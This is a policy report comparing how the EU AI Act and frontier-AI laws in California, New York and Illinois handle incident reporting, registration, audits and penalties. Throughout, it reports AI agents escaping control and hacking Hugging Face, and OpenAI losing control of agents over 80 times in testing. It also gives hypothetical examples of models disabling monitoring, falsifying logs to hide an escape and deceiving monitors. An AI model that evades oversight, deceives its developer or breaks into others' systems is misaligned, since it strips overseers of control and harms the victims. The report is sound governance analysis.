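The exemption is weaker once a model is on the market, because later tests no longer take place before release. An incident in which a released and an unreleased model act together would therefore probably be reportable, but it might not be if the unreleased model acted alone. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concluded that OpenAI had to report its models' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but that the duty may not cover future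 incidents.

Internal use is different from testing, and the Act may cover it. A model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), indicate that it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, but only "in the Union". The Act might well apply if a US developer gave an unreleased model to its engineers in Dublin for their daily work, but it probably would not if only staff in San Francisco used the model.

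### The AI Office's powers and staff

For the first year, a developer that ignored these duties faced no fine from the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can now also request documents and information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market.

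The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. For models placed on the market before August 2025, developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an incident with one of these older models may not be reportable yet.

Few people are available to use the new powers. In July 2026 the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That May, five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser. A staff of 36 can read a few dozen model reports carefully but would struggle to repeat many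 of the tests in them, especially if several companies released new models in the same month.

In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic let the EU's cybersecurity agency examine Mythos, but in late July the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Commission wanted to avoid endangering essential infrastructure or revealing sensitive information to Anthropic. The new powers should help when a company refuses access, but they don't remove these concerns.

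In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, identified verification as a weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The criticism is fair, particularly of the notification system, because the AI Office has no routine source, such as reports from cloud providers, to check a developer's compute figure against.

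The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Employees are probably the most likely to reveal an internal model that its developer has not notified. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also lodge complaints against its developer. For some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model, the office can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

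### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its formal powers within a month. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that is too late, because on 26 August the news site Euractiv published *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests.

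The first set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. It requested those summaries and information on copyright compliance.

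The second set shows how unevenly companies had complied without penalties. The summaries had been compulsory for new models for a year, and companies only had to publish them, yet the AI Office still had to write to more than 30 developers. Companies that hadn't published a summary may also have paid little attention to their other duties.

A provider that ignores a request, or answers with incorrect or misleading information, risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches. This makes a request a much stronger tool than a dialogue. The AI Office can also use requests to ask about events that a company didn't consider serious enough to report. This partly makes up for the narrow definition of an incident, but the AI Office has to know what to ask.

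The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests in August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. Constantin could not verify the report independently, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had named the same two companies five days earlier.

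By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The formal incident reports had probably not given the Commission a complete count, since it still had to ask for the number.

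## California's SB 53: incident reports and risk summaries to the state

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required frontier developers to report certain incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) since it took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must also send OES confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not create a register of developers or require anyone to tell the state about a training run.

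### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor to assess their compliance. The public would have seen redacted records, and the attorney general could have asked for the full versions. Operators of computing clusters would have had to evaluate whether a customer intended to train a covered model, much as Egan and Heim had proposed for cloud providers.

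SB 1047 would also have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. An event that increased the risk of serious harm could count as an incident even if it hurt nobody.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the tech industry.

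A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. His objection about small models therefore applies to SB 53 at least as well. The two bills differ more in what they asked of developers, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the scope.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group whose three leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 plan for a national registry. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The group favoured mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, similar to CSET's hybrid proposal.

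Wiener based SB 53 on this report, but legislators weakened the bill on its way through the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes, of which these affected what the state would learn:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
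| Incidents | Some categories did not require harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed it.

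### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). As in the EU, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The definition depends on the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. A startup that fine-tunes another company's very large open model should therefore fall outside it, unless the fine-tuning itself uses an enormous amount of compute.

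A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates. The two groups have different duties:

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report for each released model | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
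| Confidential summaries on internal use | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalties for breaches of these duties | No | Yes |

A well-funded startup with little revenue could rent enough chips to train a frontier model. It would then have to report incidents to OES, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

OES also has no official way to find out who is covered. A developer comes under SB 53 as soon as it starts training, but it doesn't have to notify anyone or include its training compute in the transparency report. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered, which they often can't.

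### What developers publish

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version contains less information than most companies' marketing material. It gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company.

Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can do this in the "system card" many already publish with a new model. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. The EU's AI Office receives much more information from companies that follow the Code of Practice, including random samples of a model's answers in important tests.

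Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They choose most of the content, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow their framework. It must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

### Confidential summaries on internal models

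The transparency report doesn't cover models that a company keeps in-house, because "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. For these models, a large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to OES in writing.

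The most unusual part of SB 53 is that California regularly receives information about internal AI systems without having to ask for it. China's filing rules exempt these systems, and it is uncertain how far the EU's duties cover them.

How much information the state receives depends heavily on the company. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report "any" red-team tests, so a company that ran none had nothing to report. Similarly, under SB 53, a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 makes it harder to skip the assessment, because a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses internal risks, and must follow it. But the company still designs the assessment, and the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A short statement that the company considers the risk low might be enough. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require the summaries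 to address any of the four categories that Charnock and colleagues wanted developers to cover (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance).

If a company files a summary on 1 April and starts using a much more capable model on 2 April, OES may hear nothing about that model until July. The law doesn't define a "reasonable" schedule, so a company could try to lengthen the interval between summaries.

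### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The words in quotation marks are from the statute.

| Event | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights | It "results in death or bodily injury" |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The risk must meet the law's definition of "catastrophic" |
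| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | It must be one "causing death or bodily injury" |
| A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer | It does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and also "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

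- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first and third kinds of incident always require death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to tell California, although the EU's Code of Practice requires a report within five days. The developer would probably also not have to tell California if an agent escaped its control and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone. For this reason, the state concluded that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety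 law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Property damage alone can make an incident of the second kind reportable, but on the most natural reading only if it exceeds $1 billion. "Property" includes intangible property such as data, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. A developer could argue that it didn't have to report a break-in that cost the victim $900 million.

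Only the fourth kind covers near misses. A model's deception of its developer counts if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no harm follows.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident again in its section on whistleblowers. That definition includes theft of model weights that leads to death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. If legislators had used the same wording for companies' duty to report incidents, the duty would have covered many more thefts.

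### How far the exception for evaluations reaches

The exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception.

1. Testers give a model an opportunity to disable its monitoring software and then lie about it, and the model takes the opportunity. This is the purpose of the test, so the developer does not have to report it.
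2. Testers measure how well a model can find software vulnerabilities. During the test, the model falsifies its logs to hide from its monitors that it has left the test environment. The developer designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so the exception should not apply.
3. A model deceives its monitors during reinforcement learning. Training is not an evaluation, so the exception should not apply here either.

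In the second and third cases, the developer would have to report the deception only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law initially leaves that judgment to the developer. An agent can also leave its test environment without deceiving anyone, for example by exploiting an unnoticed bug, and this would not be an incident of the fourth kind.

The law may also fail to cover incidents involving models still in training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that intends to pass this threshold is already a frontier developer, but if its model misbehaves when training has used only 6 × 10^25 operations, the developer could argue that the model isn't yet a frontier model. The report form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use, so legislators clearly meant to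 cover at least some unreleased models.

### Deadlines and the content of a report

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the developer must still report the incident to OES within the 15 days. If a company discovered on 1 March that its model was helping someone build a biological weapon, and the case qualified as an incident, it would have to alert law enforcement by 2 March and OES by 16 March.

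The law does not define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' lawyers, advises companies to define the term themselves. Monitoring software might flag an incident a month before an employee reads the alert. If discovery means that a person has recognised the incident, a company that reads its alerts slowly gets more time to report.

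The report gives the date of the incident, a "short and plain" description of it, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to, so OES might never receive the root-cause analysis that the EU's Code requires.

OES has to review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand documents, question employees or test the model. An official who found a report unconvincing would have to rely on the company's cooperation or turn to the attorney general.

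### Confidentiality, penalties and annual summaries

Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and reports from employees are exempt from California's public records law. OES and the attorney general can pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

From January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because only a few companies train models above the threshold, so even a brief description of a notable incident could identify the developer. If OES avoids this by publishing little more than a total, outside researchers will learn hardly anything about what caused the incidents.

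A large developer that fails to report an incident, or publishes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest large developer and far less for the leading ones. The EU's maximum is at least 3%. California's penalty probably deters developers mainly through embarrassment, since a lawsuit would make the failure public.

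### How a federal rule could replace reports to the state

OES can decide to accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own reporting requirements. The procedure has four steps.

1. OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard for incident reporting must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
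2. A developer that wants to use this route declares its intention to OES.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, it also complies with SB 53's incident-reporting section. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates SB 53.
4. OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

The federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer could report only to a federal agency, and OES would learn about an incident only if that agency shared the information. California could still punish a failure to report but might lose its best means of noticing one. A developer that chose a voluntary federal guideline, however, would be bound by it in California.

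When SB 53 took effect, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) had few federal rules it could designate as substitutes for the state's incident reporting requirements, because Trump had revoked the federal reporting order a year earlier. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Employees as a second source

SB 53 gives the state one source of information that doesn't depend on a company's management. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company.

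A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to it, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. SB 53 largely grants the whistleblower protection the Bengio group requested, but only to some of the people who might see a problem. An engineer who works on data centres and notices strange behaviour by a model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

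### The first year

In early 2026, Mondaq reported that OES had not yet released its official reporting system, although the law had taken effect, and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime. OES has since opened an online portal for developers and the public. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes the portal on the page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

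Because the reports are confidential, the public has little evidence of how well companies have complied. Shortly before the law took effect, Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents. He thought the law's effect would depend heavily on how well the state enforced it and what resources the agencies received.

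The incidents of 2026 soon showed how narrow the definition was. In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, becoming the first major developer to ask for changes (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico for the request). The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout model development, to stop models from bypassing the developer's own security controls. The proposal would fill an important gap, but the passages quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mention monitoring and security measures, not reports to the state.

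On 27 October, the Assembly's privacy and public safety committees held a joint oversight hearing on the results of SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired it, said it wasn't acceptable to release models "into the wild" and then accept the consequences, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. She promised a comprehensive package of bills in the next session.

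The state has also obtained information by other means. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report such a case only if it caused death or injury or met another of the law's demanding definitions of a reportable incident.

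### "Trust but verify" and its critics

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of SB 53's approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check their claims.

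The argument for letting companies design their own safety rules is reasonable, because few officials could write detailed ones for frontier models. But verification is much weaker in the statute than in the theory. SB 53 bans false statements and protects some whistleblowers, but it requires no audit and gives OES no right to inspect.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to build up the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that could fully automate AI research. They also identify choices that OES and other agencies face now, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. Several of the writers have since changed jobs, including Cuéllar, who now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who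 now works at OES.

Critics thought from the start that legislators had conceded too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill, and the list of amendments supports this. Others told CalMatters that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, disinformation and environmental damage. They object more to the law's purpose than to its design, since a law on catastrophes can reasonably leave these harms to other laws. The secrecy of the reports is a more serious problem for "trust but verify", because it prevents outside experts from checking the claims in them.

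In February 2026 Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53, but by September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. On incident reporting, at least, he is probably right that the state would have learned more under the earlier bill, because it did not require an injury before an incident had to be reported.

### The changes proposed in November 2026

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. They regulate who may conduct audits but do not require any developer to be audited (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Nine days later, he ordered state agencies to work on stronger safety rules, including a shutdown power that Kuang (2026) traces to the bill Newsom had vetoed (*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

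The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2023 registry plan and the Bengio group's papers, was one of the four outside experts, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The table draws on CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and on the account in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan.

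| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Report if it causes death or injury | Report every case |
| Main deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Outside checks | None required | Ongoing evaluation by licensed auditors, with full findings going to the state |
| Computing power | No report | Quarterly report on how the company divides it, including the share for AI that does AI research |
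| Whistleblowers | Some current employees | Contractors and former employees too |

The quarterly report would be California's first form of compute reporting. It would show how far a company had automated its own research, which the size of a single training run does not reveal. As Wiblin points out, the drafters would have to define "AI research" tightly, or companies could avoid the requirement by relabelling the work.

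If developers had to report every loss of control, OES would probably receive many more reports. It could manage the more than 80 cases from OpenAI alone, but if every large developer had a similar number, with each report due within two days, OES would need staff who could quickly tell a harmless escape from the start of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this volume problem, though the reports would also include many of the near misses that SB 53 excludes.

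None of this was law at the beginning of December. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. The Legislature was due to return on 7 December. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

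## New York's register of developers and the 72-hour reporting laws

On 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will start registering the largest frontier AI developers, which California has never done. Both states will also give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. In most other respects, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's SB 53, including its narrow definition of an incident.

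Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. She signed its replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The replacement, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the first version and became Article 44-B of the General Business Law.

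### Who has to register in New York

Only a "large frontier developer" has to register. New York defines the term as California does, by training compute above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. Wherever it is headquartered, such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a "disclosure statement" and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

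The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out what the company has to file:

- every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main office and its New York offices;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds at least 5% or did so in the past five years, and for a public company only holders of at least 50%;
- three contacts who can answer questions from the government.

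The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will keep the register. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported DIGIT's first full-time appointment in September. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. They will also share the office's operating costs, which may help it hire more people.

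### A register of companies, not models

Nothing on that list concerns a model. A company files the same statement regardless of how many frontier models it has, and it doesn't have to disclose what it is training or how much compute it is using. DIGIT will learn who owns a developer and whom to call in an emergency, which is useful. But officials already know about companies like OpenAI. They would gain more from the registration of a company they had never heard of, which is probably the kind most likely to overlook the duty to register.

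Under the renewal rule, a company has to update its statement when a frontier model changes hands. But the statement doesn't have to name any models, so DIGIT would struggle to notice a missing update.

DIGIT might be able to fix this without new legislation. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could try to require developers to list the models they are training and the compute planned for each. That would bring New York much closer to the register that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted, though a developer could object that legislators had asked only for details about the company.

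The penalty for not registering is small. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can impose $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general might also be able to treat a missing statement as a failure to submit a required document, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

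Hadfield and colleagues wanted to make it illegal to use an unregistered model, so that customers would do some of the enforcement. New York puts no such duty on customers, but DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers that they can check. A company's absence from the list will be harder to interpret, because outsiders can often find out a company's revenue but not whether it has trained a model above the threshold. In mid-November, the state had not said who had registered, and the portal was behind a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

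### What starts the 72-hour clock

Every frontier developer, including those too small to have to register, must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, although only large developers face civil penalties. The developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2027, engineers find that a frontier model has falsified its logs to escape monitoring, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely, but they don't yet know how it did so. The company must report to DIGIT by noon on 4 March and can continue investigating afterwards. California's deadline would be 16 March. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, warns companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

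New York's wording improves on California's "discover", which SB 53 doesn't define, because a company can't postpone the deadline by calling its findings preliminary. But a company that is slow to read its monitoring alerts could still argue that it learned the facts only when someone read them.

Like California, New York also sets a 24-hour deadline for warning the police or another authority of an imminent risk to life. Infobae notes that this warning doesn't replace the report to DIGIT.

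The report can be as brief as California's, which suits a three-day deadline because a company will rarely understand the causes of an incident by then. As in California, the developer may amend the report later but doesn't have to. DIGIT can consider rules requiring more information after an incident, and without them it may never receive an analysis of the cause.

### Almost the same incidents as in California

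New York defines four kinds of critical safety incident in almost the same words as California. In both states, stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury.

The version Hochul signed in December 2025 was broader. Its categories, listed by National Law Review, included the theft, accidental release or "escape" of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. None of these mentions injury. By adopting California's definition instead, New York gave up the chance to learn about many near misses. It will receive reports up to 12 days earlier than California does, but largely about the same few events.

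The two laws differ more in their scope and procedures. New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only in San Francisco, an incident involving that model would fall outside the RAISE Act. That exclusion would not apply if some of the engineers developing the model worked in Manhattan.

New York also handles federal reporting better. Like California's OES, DIGIT can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting duty. But a developer that does this in New York must send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it files the original with the federal government. California doesn't require copies, so OES could be left unaware of the incidents.

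### Internal models and confidential reports

Large developers must send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Department of Financial Services wants these within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If a company starts using a new model internally on 2 January, its first summary covering that model may not be due until 30 April, almost four months later. A company can propose a different schedule, but DIGIT must agree to it. In California, the developer only has to inform OES of its choice.

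New York's public records law will not apply to the incident reports or the summaries of internal risk, even after DIGIT passes them to another agency. The public will instead get annual reports from DIGIT, starting in January 2028, which will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

DIGIT will have few ways to check what it receives. The Act doesn't require audits. The December version banned retaliation against employees, according to National Law Review, but the replacement contains no whistleblower protection, so employees will have to rely on other laws. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. More than 80 scientists will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, but they can study only what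 companies disclose publicly. They may be able to show that a released model is less safe than its developer claims, but they will be much less help with unreleased models.

### Illinois adds an independent audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act creates a register of large frontier developers, which opens on the same day as New York's and requires much the same details about the company, its owners and its contacts. According to the National Law Review, the act covers four kinds of incident that closely resemble those in the other two states, and a loss of control again counts only if it causes death or injury.

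A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. It reports to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If there is an imminent risk to life, the developer again has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority. Incident reporting appears to start on 1 January 2027, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

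From 1 January 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins note that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The auditor, who must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. Since compliance includes reporting incidents, an auditor with access to a company's monitoring logs could find incidents the company never reported. The audit would therefore provide a means of independent verification, which Kwon and Casper did not find in the California and New York laws.

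The yearly audit will be a slow and partial check. It could uncover an incident many months after the reporting deadline, and throughout 2027 Illinois will have to trust developers as much as New York does. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the audit report, and send both to the state within 30 days of receiving the report. If officials see only the redacted version, they may lack the technical details needed to judge a disputed incident themselves.

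| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | None | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger for an incident report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Almost identical | Closely similar |
| Main deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
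| Recipient | OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### Duplicated filings, uneven definitions and learning between states

A developer may have to report a single incident in 2027 to four offices in three states, and a large developer will have to register twice. Critics of separate state laws, including those who have tried to override them at the federal level, can reasonably call this duplication. The Paypers notes that large developers will face overlapping duties from the start of 2027.

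The extra paperwork shouldn't be a serious burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer could write one report to meet the 72-hour deadline and send much the same text to every office. The extra work is more noticeable during a serious incident, when the people who understand it are also trying to stop it. A shared form for all three states would remove most of this work. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for something similar in New York. They say the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want common standards for describing incidents and infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting.

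The complaint about uneven definitions is weak at the moment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states and that a common state model is emerging. Officials could still interpret the same words differently, because each agency will judge separately, from confidential reports, whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." The definitions themselves could also diverge soon. If California adopts the November 2026 recommendations, developers there will have to report every loss of control, while New York and Illinois will still require reports only of those that cause death or injury.

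Supporters of state laws answer that states can act while Congress does not, and can learn from one another. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. New York added a register and a clearer deadline to California's model, and Illinois then added an audit, which is some evidence that states are learning from one another.

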